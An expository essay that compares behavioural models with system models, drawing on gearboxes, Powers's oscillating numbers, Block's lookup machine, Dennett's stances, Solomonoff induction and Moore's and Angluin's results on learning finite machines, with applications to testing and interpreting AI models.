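# Whether interacting with a system can replace a model of how it works

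## Behavioural models, system models and what each is for

Scientists, engineers and economists study complicated systems in two broad ways. They can act on a system, record its responses and fit a model to the record. Or they can work out what parts it has and how the parts affect each other, and derive its behaviour from that. Researchers in several fields have long asked how far the first approach can go without any account of the parts. The question is now a practical one in artificial intelligence, where developers assess their models mainly by giving them inputs and scoring the outputs.

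In *Gears vs Behavior* (2019), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth imagines a closed box with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Turning the crank spins the wheel. A data-science competition asks teams to predict the wheel's rotation from the crank's. The organisers collect hundreds of thousands of measurements, release 70% for fitting and keep the other 30% for scoring. Hundreds of teams enter, and several of the best combine their entries into one large statistical model. It predicts the wheel's rotation almost perfectly, but nothing in it corresponds to a gear.

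Two such boxes, one with three gears inside and one with five, can turn the wheel in exactly the same way. In each box the gears stand in a row, each meshing with the next. One turn of a gear with N₁ teeth drives a neighbour with N₂ teeth through N₁/N₂ of a turn, in the opposite direction. With three gears, each turn of the crank therefore moves the wheel by (−N₁/N₂) × (−N₂/N₃) = N₁/N₃ turns, so the size of the middle gear has no effect. With five gears, the three middle gears cancel in the same way, as do the four reversals of direction, and the result is N₁/N₅. If the first gears have the same number of teeth in both boxes, the last gears do too, and all the gears are rigid and run without slack, then the boxes are behaviourally equivalent, meaning that no permitted experiment on inputs and outputs can tell them apart. Weighing the boxes might well tell them apart, but it is not a permitted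 experiment.

The box is an example of a system, meaning a thing under study that has inputs (the crank), outputs (the wheel) and a process connecting them. Probing a system means choosing its inputs and recording its outputs. A system's state is whatever inside it determines, together with the next input, what it does next. The concept of state is hardly needed to describe a box of rigid gears, because the wheel's rotation at any moment follows from the crank's rotation at that moment. If the box contained a flywheel, a heavy disc that keeps spinning once set in motion, the wheel's rotation would also depend on earlier cranking.

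Powers (2009), in *Modeling systems*, describes an even smaller system, made of two numbers. At every step, A grows by a fifth of B, and then B falls by a fifth of the new A. If A starts at 100 and B at 0, A goes from 100 to 96 to 88.16, continues down past zero, and returns close to its starting value after about 31 steps, tracing a wave. Someone who sees only that A is about 96 can't tell whether it will rise or fall next, because that depends on whether B is positive or negative. The system's state therefore includes both numbers.

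A behavioural model, such as the winning entry in the competition, is fitted to a system's inputs and outputs and makes no claim about the system's internals. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed this approach of studying things by examining their output and its relation to their input. De Florio (2014), in *Behavior, Organization, Substance*, points out that this method leaves out structure and organisation, and so applies equally to natural and artificial objects, hardware and software, individuals and groups.

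A system model describes the parts of a system and how they relate, and its user derives the system's behaviour from that description. Wentworth's test for a system model is whether opening the box could refute it even if it had predicted all the outward behaviour correctly. Opening the three-gear box would refute a five-gear model of it, even though all the model's predictions about the wheel are correct.

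*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expresses much the same distinction in symbols for neural networks. It writes an AI model as a function f_θ from possible inputs X to outputs Y, where θ stands for the numbers learned in training. Behavioural study looks at the pairs (x, f_θ(x)) for inputs x in a finite test set D within X. Mechanistic study looks at θ and at the values the network computes between x and the output.

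Data from the same source can be used to build either a behavioural model or a system model. In the nineteenth century the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and found small biases. A table of how often each face came up is a behavioural model of a die. In 1979 the physicist E. T. Jaynes combined Wolf's throws with some general knowledge of how people make dice, and concluded that the white die was slightly shorter along the axis through the 3 and the 4 than along the other two. As Wentworth notes in retelling the case, this is a claim about the die itself, which anyone who found it could check with callipers. Jaynes's claim counts as a system model even though it does not give the size of the difference, because a system model can be very incomplete.

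### Kinds of access

The kind of model an investigator can build depends partly on their access to the system. Black-box access lets them see only inputs and outputs, while internal access lets them inspect or alter the parts.

Work on AI auditing makes finer distinctions, using terms from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as the model's probabilities for the next word. White-box access is full access to the system, including the ability to train the model further. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, training data and other facts about how the developer made and deployed the system. Jaynes's knowledge of die-making was roughly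 this kind of information.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same scale for tests by outside evaluators. Its black-box access, which excludes a model's internals, sometimes includes the chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before answering.

Access also affects which system is being studied. A person who tests a chatbot through its public interface may be testing a language model together with the company's filters on its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues observe that nobody can study those filters separately with black-box access. The tester can't tell from a refusal alone whether it came from the model or a filter.

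### Four jobs for a model

People want models for different reasons. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as finer control or better design. It helps to separate four uses for a model.

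1. Predicting the system under conditions that somebody has already tested. The owner of the gearbox wants to know where the wheel will be after another turn at the usual speed.
2. Predicting it under conditions that nobody has tested, such as a much higher speed.
3. Steering it, which means choosing inputs so that the output reaches a target and stays there.
4. Repairing or redesigning it. The wheel has begun to slip, or a customer wants it to turn twice as fast for each turn of the crank.

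Forecasting, steering and repair make different demands. A forecast has to be right before the event. Somebody who steers can often watch the wheel, notice that it has gone too far and turn the crank back, so errors matter less if they show up quickly and do little harm in the meantime. Repair usually requires deciding which part to change. In an AI model, the comparable task might be to remove a piece of dangerous knowledge and leave the rest intact. Barez and colleagues suggest that a developer may need to locate the components that encode that knowledge to do this. The owner of the gearbox can also use a blunter remedy and replace the whole box, just as a developer can retrain a network without finding the component at fault.

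So whether interaction can replace a model of how a system works may depend on which of these jobs the model is for. Even for the same job, the answer could differ between a gearbox and a national economy.

### Three kinds of "other state"

People who favour system models often say that these models cover states nobody has yet observed. In everyday speech, "other state" can mean three different things, and the gearbox can illustrate all three.

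Somebody might attach a motor to the crank and turn it faster than anyone could by hand. The gears are the same, but the speed is well outside the range of the measurements. Statisticians call this distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was fitted or tested on and the inputs it receives later. For a language model, it might be a request about a subject that no tester raised.

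A box with a flywheel can enter a new internal state without any unusual input. If the people who gathered the data always let the box come to rest between trials, and a later user gives the crank an ordinary quarter turn while the flywheel is still spinning hard, the box may do something that appears nowhere in the record. Similarly, an AI agent that keeps notes between tasks can receive the same instruction when its notes are empty or after it has been filling them for a month.

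The parts can also change. Wentworth's box may have a switch on top that disconnects the gears, and nobody has ever thrown it. Once somebody does, turning the crank no longer moves the wheel. Further training similarly changes a neural network's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Barez and colleagues point out that when a model changes after release, earlier test results describe a previous snapshot, not the model now running.

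The boundaries between these cases depend on how the investigator describes the system. If the switch counts as an input alongside the crank, then throwing it is just an input that nobody has tried. Conversations with a language model have the same ambiguity, because the text so far is part of the input when we consider a single reply, but it is the state when we consider the whole exchange. A system model can also cover one kind of other state and miss another. For example, a drawing that shows every gear but omits the switch may be useful when the motor arrives, but it won't help when somebody throws the switch.

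### Why a readable network is still opaque

Anyone who has a copy of a large neural network can read every number in it, yet researchers regularly describe such networks as opaque. The networks behind chatbots consist of weights and a fixed procedure for using them. The procedure converts a text into numbers, combines these with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. A computer can record all the intermediate results, which are called activations. Barez and colleagues point out that people who study biological brains cannot record brain activity this completely.

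Large language models are hard to understand partly because of their size. TechSpot's *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms* puts a single modern system at hundreds of billions of parameters, enough to cover entire cities if printed. A bigger difficulty is that nobody chose the values of those parameters. Developers design a training procedure, which adjusts the parameters until the outputs improve. They therefore have no equivalent of a gearbox maker's drawing, from which the maker can explain what each gear is for.

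It is also unclear what the parts are. The obvious candidates are the units engineers built in: neurons, which each compute one number; attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text; and whole layers. Sharkey and colleagues review reasons to doubt all three. Single neurons and attention heads tend to respond to several seemingly unrelated kinds of thing, and some representations may stretch across layers. A complete list of the positions of the atoms in a gearbox would present a similar problem, because the reader would still have to work out which atoms make up a gear and which gear drives which.

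Sharkey and colleagues describe three steps for getting from such a list to a system model. Investigators break the object into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and then test those hypotheses. For the gearbox, this might mean grouping atoms into gears, guessing that the second gear passes motion from the first to the third, and jamming the second gear to see whether the wheel stops. If a hypothesis fails, they revise either their description of the parts or the way they divided the object. Researchers understood only in retrospect that one small network had learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, by using a Fourier transform, a method based on waves.

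Some findings fall between raw access and a system model. For example, researchers can train a simple classifier to predict a property from a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. This classifier is usually called a "probe", but "activation probe" is clearer because "probing" can also mean choosing inputs and recording outputs. A successful activation probe shows that the information is present in the activations. To find out whether the network uses that information, researchers have to alter the activations and see what happens to the output.

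A person who wants to know how a language model will behave across a whole class of inputs, most of which nobody will try, needs a description with fewer and larger parts than the weights. The weights could be called a perfect system model, since they describe parts and relations, and anybody who has them can compute the network's output for any given input. But computing it means running the network one input at a time, which amounts to probing a copy. Powers similarly points out that hardly anyone who reads the rules for his two numbers, A and B, would foresee the wave. About 31 steps of arithmetic reveal that whole pattern, whereas a language model accepts far more texts than anyone could ever run through it.

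## The argument that a record of behaviour predicts only that behaviour

The case for system models rests mostly on conditions that nobody has tried yet. Powers calls a change of conditions the "ultimate test" of a model. In *Gears vs Behavior*, Wentworth writes that if somebody changes something about a system, a model trained only on inputs and outputs "will fail completely". Neither of them numbers his steps, but the argument they share comes to this:

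1. A behavioural model gets all its information about a system from a record of inputs and outputs.
2. Different systems could have produced the same record.
3. Those systems may behave differently under conditions that are missing from the record.
4. A system model describes the parts and their relations, so its user can work out what the system would do under those conditions.

Conclusion: a behavioural model predicts only behaviour like that already observed, while a system model also covers states and conditions that nobody has tried.

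Premise 1 is close to a definition, but it omits the assumptions that every method of fitting adds to the record. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* (2026) notes a basic lesson of machine learning, that every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, which lead it to succeed in some circumstances and fail in others. For example, a straight line drawn through measurements at ten crank speeds also gives a prediction for a speed twice the highest one measured. Behavioural models therefore do make predictions outside the record, but the record alone gives no reason to trust those predictions.

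Premise 2 is true of the boxes with three and five gears, but those boxes don't support premise 3. As long as the gears stay rigid and intact, both boxes respond identically to every turn of the crank, including turns that nobody has made, so an owner can predict the wheel without knowing which box it is. Supporting premise 3 requires systems whose recorded behaviour matches but whose other behaviour differs, such as two boxes, only one of which has a switch that disconnects the gears.

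Premise 4 holds only if the system model correctly represents whatever has changed and its user can derive the consequences. Wentworth's conclusion is milder than the one above. He accepts that behavioural models can predict very well when data are abundant and nobody expects new kinds of input or changes to the system.

### Changing the start and changing the rule

Powers's system of two numbers shows where the argument works. Its rules are

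A := A + kB, then B := B − kA,

where ":=" means "replace the value on the left with the one on the right", and k is 0.2. In the run that starts with A at 100 and B at 0, A's wave is 360°/θ steps long, where θ is the angle whose cosine is 1 − k²/2. For k = 0.2 this gives about 31.4 steps.

Suppose an analyst fits a curve to that run, a wave about 100 high that repeats every 31.4 steps. The curve predicts the rest of the run almost perfectly. If A starts at 50 instead, the real wave is half as high and the curve is wrong from the beginning. If A starts at 100 but k becomes 0.4, the real wave repeats every 15.6 steps. After eight steps, the curve predicts about 7, but the actual value of A is about −101. Someone who has the equations can put in the new numbers and get both cases right.

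This comparison is a little unfair, because a single curve is a poor behavioural model. A better analyst would look for a rule that links successive values of A, and could find that each value is 1.96 times the value before it, minus the value before that. A is still 100 after the first step, so the next value is 1.96 × 100 − 100 = 96, and the one after that is 1.96 × 96 − 100 = 88.16. The analyst can find this rule without knowing that B exists, and can confirm it on runs with many different starting values. Once the analyst has seen two values from a run, the rule predicts the rest of A correctly, whatever the starting values.

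The rule still fails when k changes. The number 1.96 is 2 − k², but nobody could learn that from runs in which k was always 0.2, because those runs fit 1.76 + k equally well. When k rises to 0.4, 2 − k² gives 1.84 and a faster wave, whereas 1.76 + k gives 2.16, which would make A grow without limit. No number of further runs at k = 0.2 would distinguish the two formulas, but the equations do, because they show where k enters.

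The advantage has limits. The person with the equations has to know that k has changed, and to what. If k changes without anyone noticing, both models give the same wrong forecast. The analyst can also recover quickly. Once the altered system has produced 100, 100 and 84, the analyst can calculate the new multiplier, 1.84, in one line. By then the analyst has made one bad forecast, 96 instead of 84, which hardly matters in this example but could matter a great deal if the forecast concerned a bridge.

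### Records that miss part of the system

In Powers's system, one run is enough to work out what happens from any other starting value, because halving the starting value halves the wave. Many systems are harder to predict from one run. A nerve cell, for example, may settle into rest or rhythmic firing, depending on its starting state. Mathematicians call each long-run pattern an attractor, and the set of starting states that lead to it a basin.

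Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, studied methods that learn a system's dynamics from recordings of its behaviour over time, mostly with neural networks. These methods do well inside one basin of attraction, and can reproduce even chaotic systems from quite short recordings. But the researchers prove that black-box versions will generally not learn a model that holds across the whole system unless they have suitable built-in assumptions about its structure. If the learned model misses an attractor, its error is proportional to the size of that attractor's basin. The researchers also tested the main families of methods, which failed in this way. An analyst who has recorded a system from thousands of starting values, all in one basin, may therefore still know nothing about how it behaves from some starting values outside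 that basin.

This is good evidence for the argument, but its condition about built-in assumptions is important. In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) studied the harder case in which the rules change, as when k goes from 0.2 to 0.4. They call prediction beyond the observed regimes "essentially unresolved". Earlier researchers had trained single models on many related systems, and these models often developed internal features that tracked whichever parameter varied between the systems. However, the models still tended to need retraining when a system passed a tipping point into a new kind of behaviour. Trede and colleagues traced this to three mismatches between the models' assumptions and the usual properties of physical systems. They report that models with different assumptions made accurate predictions in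 regimes from which they had seen no data.

If that result holds up widely, the argument's conclusion is too strong, because nobody opened those systems to look at their parts. But the researchers got the improvement by combining the recordings with knowledge of how physical systems in general behave, much as Jaynes added knowledge of how people make dice.

### A machine that looks up its replies

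The philosopher Ned Block gave an extreme example of how different systems can produce the same record in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was criticising the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person for a fixed time, such as an hour, and tries to tell which is which. Block imagined programmers who list every series of sentences that anyone could type in an hour. They keep the conversations in which at least one side makes sense. To make the replies convincing, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

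The judge types a sentence, and the machine finds all the conversations on its list that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints the fourth. It can continue this way for the whole hour, whatever the judge types. Block concluded that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every reply beforehand.

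Block was arguing about intelligence, and he didn't claim that a behavioural model of his machine would make bad predictions. Someone who expected the machine to talk like Aunt Bertha would predict its behaviour well for an hour. After that, the machine's list would run out, while Aunt Bertha could keep talking. Anyone who had looked inside the machine would have expected this. Block replied to complaints about the time limit that programmers could prepare a list for a test of any given length, and that people eventually stop talking too.

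Block also considered the size of the list. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation has a hundred sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that his argument required only that the machine be logically possible. That may be enough for a point about the concept of intelligence, but it doesn't help someone who wants to predict a real conversational system by recording what it does. The record will always cover a tiny fraction of the possible conversations, so any useful behavioural model has to generalise beyond it.

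Later in the paper Block imagined a different machine, which predicts what a person would type by computing the movements of every particle in their body. He pointed out that if this machine could predict an hour of typing, the same apparatus might predict a decade of it, because it would just keep solving the same equations. By contrast, on these figures the list becomes 10¹⁵ times longer with each extra sentence. Powers's two equations have the same advantage over a table of his 32 steps.

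### Predicting a breakdown

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) described three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of nature to the machine's physical condition. From the design stance, one works out what the program will do, assuming that each part does its job. From the intentional stance, one treats the machine as a rational player with goals and information, and asks what its best move would be.

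Dennett claimed that people can predict a malfunction only from the physical stance, unless a designer has arranged for the thing to fail after a certain time. His reason was that a prediction from the design stance assumes that all the parts work. In *True Believers* (1981), he gave the example of an alarm clock. Almost anybody can tell from the outside when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but they would need to consider its physics to predict what it would do if filled with liquid helium.

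If Dennett is right, having a system model isn't always enough. A drawing of a gearbox that shows the number of teeth on each gear is a system model, and one can use it to work out the speed of the wheel for any speed of the crank. But it doesn't show the speed at which the teeth will snap off, which depends on what the gears are made of. To predict the effect of a change, such as turning the crank faster, the model has to include the properties of the parts that determine that effect.

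John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, thought Dennett's claim was too strong. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), written before the essay was published, he observed that someone who notices an alarm clock running slow can predict when it will ring without knowing whether it contains gears or transistors. This seems right, because a fault that has begun to show is part of the record like any other behaviour. A manufacturer with records of earlier failures can also estimate how many of next year's clocks will break, but can't use those records to predict the effect of a kind of damage that none of the clocks has suffered, such as the liquid helium.

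Ordinary users can often predict a system without knowing how it works. The post *prediction and capacity to represent* (sbenthall, 2014) claimed that an agent is predictable only if its internal structure is knowable. A commenter, Wes_W, replied that almost nothing their car did could surprise them, although they didn't know how cars work. They needed a more knowledgeable person's help only for unusual problems. Wes_W added that the example might be unfair, because manufacturers design cars for people who know nothing about engines.

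The intentional stance doesn't fit well into the division between behavioural models and system models, because someone using it can predict behaviour under new conditions without a record of past behaviour or a model of the parts. A chess player, for example, can look for the best move and so make a reasonable guess about what a machine will do in a position that has never occurred before. Dennett reported in 1971 that the best chess computers had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, and that treating them as rational players worked when no other method was manageable.

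Such predictions depend on the assumption that the machine plays well. Dennett called them "very precarious", since a weakness in the design can falsify them without warning. *grokking the intentional stance*, a page on the forum LessWrong, raises the same doubt about one argument that AI could cause human extinction. If a system has acted like a rational agent in every situation so far, but none of those situations involved human extinction, it isn't obvious why anyone should trust the same method to predict its behaviour in a situation that does.

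Dennett thought people could switch between stances. He suggested the intentional stance for someone playing against the computer, the design stance for someone who wants to redesign it, and the physical stance for someone repairing it.

### A difference of kind or of degree

Every system model leaves something unexplained. Powers's equations don't explain why k is 0.2, and a drawing of a gearbox represents each gear as a solid block. Some of Wentworth's readers have therefore argued that behavioural models and system models lie on a continuum. Suppose an experimenter finds, by trial and error, a formula for how a weighted wheel rolls down slopes of many angles. The formula covers more cases than a note of the best weights for one slope, even though the experimenter still doesn't know the physical laws behind it.

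Wentworth replied that the distinction is binary. A behavioural model treats the whole system as one block, whereas a system model has at least two, and even the first division allows a new kind of prediction. If somebody divides a gearbox into two halves and checks that they affect each other only through the shaft between them, they can predict how one half will behave when somebody hits the other with a hammer, even though the data include no hammer blows. Wentworth compares the work of checking to an investment, because the results apply only to this gearbox and related ones, whereas a statistical method can be used on data from any system.

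He has a point about the first division, but the readers' point still holds. A model with two halves doesn't help predict what happens when a single tooth breaks. In Powers's system, if k depended on the temperature of the room, the equations would fail on a hot day just as the 1.96 rule does. Someone worried about a particular change needs to know whether the model describes the thing that changes, and the binary test doesn't show that.

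### The ideal predictor

*Gears vs Behavior* contains an awkward concession. Wentworth grants that a method called Solomonoff induction gives predictions that are optimal in the long run, without any view of the system's insides. Solomonoff proposed it in 1964, in several versions. In the simplest, the predictor sees a sequence of 0s and 1s and has to give a probability for the next digit. It considers every rule for assigning probabilities to sequences that a computer could follow, and averages them:

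ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x) + …

Here x is the sequence so far, μᵢ(x) is the probability that rule i gives to x, and wᵢ is a positive weight chosen in advance, where the weights sum to at most 1. The predicted probability that the next digit is 1 is ξ(x followed by 1) divided by ξ(x). As digits arrive, rules that gave them low probabilities have less and less influence on the prediction.

The guarantee follows from the inequality ξ(x) ≥ wᵢμᵢ(x), which holds because the sum includes the term wᵢμᵢ(x) and no term is negative. A predictor's loss on each digit is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that digit, and its total loss is the sum of these losses. Taking logarithms of the inequality shows that the average's total loss can exceed that of rule i by at most −log wᵢ. If the rule started with a weight of 1/1024, the excess is never more than 10 (with logarithms to base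 2), even after a billion digits. As Sterkenburg explains, this holds for every rule in the sum and for every sequence.

The number of outright mistakes is also limited. For a sequence that a program can generate, it is at most about 1.4 times the length of the program, according to Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that the predictions improve quickly if the sequence isn't too complex, and that similar results hold for forecasts many steps ahead.

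A program for Powers's wave is very short, so the ideal predictor would soon predict it correctly. It could even handle a change in k, because adding the instruction "at step 1,000, set k to 0.4" makes the program only slightly longer and so hardly raises the limit on total errors. This seems to refute the argument directly, since the record is the predictor's only input.

The bound is less reassuring than it may seem because it limits the number of errors but not their timing. The errors can all fall just after step 1,000, when somebody would most want a good forecast. Up to that point, a program that changes its behaviour at step 1,000 and one that doesn't fit the data equally well, and Solomonoff's method favours the one without the change because it is shorter.

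The guarantee also covers only what actually happens. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) states it for an agent that acts as well as predicts, where it applies to predictions about the actions the agent goes on to take. If nobody ever throws the switch on the gearbox, the guarantee does not cover predictions about what throwing it would do.

Another problem is that no computer can run the ideal predictor. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the essential argument in 1963, and Sterkenburg gives a short version. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by calculating the predictor's probabilities for the next digit at each step and choosing a digit to which it gave a probability of one half or less. A computer can carry out this rule, but the predictor never learns the sequence.

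Approximations lose some of the guarantees. The ideal method depends on a choice of programming language, and its defenders usually reply that the choice stops mattering as data accumulate. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that this reply is in tension with the use of approximations, because computable approximations do not always converge. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) bears more directly on testing. It proves that a predictor can be as close as we like to the ideal on average and still, in some environments, make a total error that grows exponentially with the environment's complexity. The proof changes the predictions only after opening sequences that the ideal predictor treats as very unlikely. This barely affects the average error, but some environments produce those sequences every time.

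It is also doubtful that the ideal predictor does without system models. Its candidates are programs, and some programs describe parts and relations. The candidates include both Powers's pair of equations and the 1.96 rule. One of Wentworth's readers gave a simpler example, in which the numbers 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19 fit both a list of those eight numbers and a test for whether a number has any divisors besides itself and 1. Only the test works above 20. A preference for short programs can sometimes lead from a record to something like the test, and Wentworth agreed that this is a way to get from behaviour to gears. In Powers's case, however, the equations and the 1.96 rule give the same values of A, so a record of A can never distinguish them.

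### When the system model is wrong

A model of a system can give an investigator great confidence in bad predictions. Suppose an investigator has a record of A alone and correctly guesses that a hidden number B interacts with it. The investigator proposes that A gains a tenth of B at each step and that B then loses four tenths of A. In the real system, both fractions are a fifth. The mistaken model still reproduces every value of A, because the two fractions affect those values only through their product, and 0.1 × 0.4 equals 0.2 × 0.2.

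Now somebody sets the first fraction to 0.4. The investigator uses the equations to predict a wave of 15.6 steps, but the real wave takes about 22. A system model is supposed to predict the effect of such a change, and here its prediction is wrong even though it passed every earlier test. Looking at B would have exposed the mistake, because after one step B would be −40 in the investigator's model and −20 in the real system.

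Medicine has similar cases. In the discussion of sbenthall's post, the commenter ChristianKl pointed out that drug companies usually look for a molecule that acts on a particular protein. A clinical trial may show that the drug helps patients, but not that it works the way the company thinks. It may be acting on something else. Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, answered that this is a wrong model that happened to make a right prediction, and that luck is a poor reason to give up modelling the insides. ChristianKl replied that more than 90% of drugs fail in trials, so every success involves luck, and suggested moving money from studying mechanisms to measuring effects better.

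The dispute depends on how often successful drugs work by the expected mechanism, and neither of them had figures for this. If most do, studying mechanisms is a good way to find drugs, but if few do, successful drugs are found mainly by testing them in trials. In either case, a doctor who relied on a mistaken mechanism to predict how a drug would interact with another could harm a patient.

Powers acknowledged this risk. He wrote that when nobody can open the system, the most one can say is that a system built like the model would have to behave as the model does. Investigators get closer to a correct model by proposing incorrect ones, finding their errors and fixing them. Much of the evidence for a system model therefore comes from interacting with the system, including the final test under changed conditions.

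### Systems that somebody has to run

The wave is hard to predict from Powers's two rules, which seems to weaken the case for system models. If someone has to run the equations to find out what they produce, the model may be little more than a copy of the system to probe.

Running a model still has practical advantages. An engineer can first try setting k to 0.4 in the equations, start B at 500, or stop halfway and read both numbers, all without risking harm to the real system.

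For some systems, a model can also give answers without being run step by step. The formula for the length of Powers's wave, for example, works for any k. The same mathematics shows that A stays within fixed limits for every k between 0 and 2, and that above 2 its swings grow forever. Nobody could establish this by trying values of k one at a time, since there are infinitely many. A model that permits this sort of reasoning is therefore much more useful than a copy of the system that can only be run.

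It is often possible to predict very little of a large program's behaviour by reasoning from its code. The designers of the chess computers that Dennett described had the complete program, and so a complete model of the system, but they still couldn't work out its moves by reasoning. They could, however, run a copy before a match and see how it replied to any position, while an opponent who met the machine only at the board had to guess.

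## Mathematical results on recovering a system by probing it

How much an investigator can learn about a system from its inputs and outputs alone depends on what they can assume about it. Mathematicians and engineers have worked out this dependence precisely for several kinds of system.

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described the general problem in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) and used the name "Black Box" for a system that is partly closed to direct observation. An engineer receives a sealed box with input and output terminals, applies voltages or other signals, and tries to deduce what is inside. The engineer writes down the input and output at every moment, then checks whether the same combination always leads to the same result. If it doesn't, the box has memory that the record doesn't show. Powers's number A would fail this check, because its next value also depends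 on the hidden B.

Ashby concluded that even a complete study of a black box determines its contents only up to isomorphism. Two systems are isomorphic if their states can be paired one to one so that paired states give the same output and, under the same input, move to states that are also paired. One of Ashby's examples, according to the notes *The Black Box*, is a heavy wheel that turns against a spring in a trough of thick liquid. A circuit with a coil, a resistor and a capacitor can follow the same equation, with electric charge in place of the wheel's angle. An engineer who sees only an input dial and an output dial can't tell which of the two the box contains. The notes also mention Claude Shannon's finding that any given behaviour can be produced by an unlimited number of relay networks.

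### Machines with a limited number of states

Also in 1956, the American mathematician Edward Moore studied machines that have a finite number of states and move between them one input at a time. A box with one button and one lamp can illustrate his main results. The lamp starts lit, goes off at the first press, stays off at the second and lights again at the third. Someone presses the button 300 times, and the lamp lights after every third press.

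The record of presses and lamp responses doesn't identify the machine, because another box that also contains a counter could respond the same way for 1,000 presses and then leave the lamp off for good. However long the investigator keeps pressing, a machine with a bigger counter could have produced the same record and could respond differently to the next press. So if the number of states has no known limit, no finite experiment can identify the machine.

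If the investigator knows that the machine has at most n states, a finite experiment is enough, as long as they can return the machine to its starting state. To see why, take two machines with at most n states each and list all their states together, at most 2n in total. Sort the states into two groups, lit and unlit. Then split any group whose members go to different groups after the same button press, and repeat until no group splits. Each round of splitting adds at least one group, and there can't be more groups than states, so the splitting ends after at most 2n − 2 rounds. So if the two machines ever behave differently, some series of at most 2n − 2 presses will show it.

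For the box with one button and at most three states, the investigator needs to look at the lamp only five times, after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 presses. They can then say that the lamp will be off after a billion presses, because a billion leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. This is a counterexample to the claim that a record of behaviour supports predictions only about behaviour like that already observed. But the investigator also had to know that the box has at most three states, a fact about its inside that no number of presses could have revealed.

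Even then, the experiment identifies the machine only up to behavioural equivalence. A box that cycles through six states and lights its lamp in the first and fourth behaves just like one that cycles through three and lights its lamp in the first. Moore proved that if a machine can get from any of its states to any other, then among all the machines that behave identically to it, exactly one has the fewest states, ignoring how the states are named. Investigators can recover this smallest machine, but they can't find out whether the real one has more states.

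Probing can also destroy the information an investigator wants. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* describes another of Moore's theorems, which says that in some machines, for any two states some experiment can tell them apart, but no experiment can determine which state the machine started in. Suppose the lamp is off and the machine is in state P, Q or R. Button 0 takes P and R to the same lit state, and Q to an unlit one. Button 1 takes P and Q to the same unlit state, and R to a lit one. If the machine started in P, pressing 0 can't distinguish P from R, and pressing 1 can't distinguish P from Q. After either press, the machine is in the same state whichever of the two it started in, so no later experiment can distinguish them.

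With two copies of the machine in the same state, the investigator could press a different button on each and work out the answer. People who test a chatbot can usually do this by opening several identical conversations, but an economist cannot, because there is only one copy of the economy.

### Learning a machine with L*

Trying every series of presses quickly becomes impractical. A machine with two buttons and at most 20 states would require about 550 billion trials. In *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987), the computer scientist Dana Angluin described L*, a method that needs far fewer trials.

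The method uses two kinds of question. A membership query is a single trial. For the lamp box, this means making a series of presses from the start and seeing whether the lamp ends up lit. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete model of the machine and asks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the answer includes a counterexample, a series of presses for which the model is wrong. _L* Search and Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata_ (2016) uses the standard name, "minimally adequate teacher", for somebody who can answer both.

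Suppose an investigator uses L* on the lamp box without knowing how many states it has. They start a table with one row, for no presses, where the lamp is lit. One press turns the lamp off, which matches no existing row, so they add a second row. After two presses the lamp is still off, so two presses look the same as one. The investigator now has a two-state model in which the lamp goes off at the first press and stays off. They show this model to the teacher, who replies that it is wrong because the lamp is lit after three presses.

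The investigator adds rows for two and three presses. The lamp is off after one press and after two, but a further press leaves it off in the first case and lights it in the second, so the machine must be in different states after one press and after two. A second column, which records the lamp after one more press, distinguishes these two states.

| Presses from the start | Lamp | Lamp after one more press |
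|---|---|---|
| 0 | lit | off |
| 1 | off | off |
| 2 | off | lit |
| 3 | lit | off |
| 4 | off | off |

The table now contains three different rows. Three presses give the same row as none, and four give the same row as one, so the new model is a ring of three states. The teacher confirms it. The investigator has made six trials, ranging from zero to five presses, and two equivalence queries.

*Learning Automata* (2024) describes the investigator's two checks. The table is closed if every further press leads to a row already in the table, and consistent if rows that look the same still look the same after any further press. The investigator adds a row or a column whenever the table fails either check, and can read a model from it once it passes both.

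Every counterexample adds at least one state to the model, so L* produces at most n − 1 wrong models of a machine with n states before it finds the right one. If the machine has two buttons and 20 states, and no counterexample is longer than 20 presses, L* needs at most about 24,000 trials. _L* Search and Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata_ presents a later version in which the number of trials grows only with the logarithm of the counterexamples' length.

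### A lock with a six-digit code

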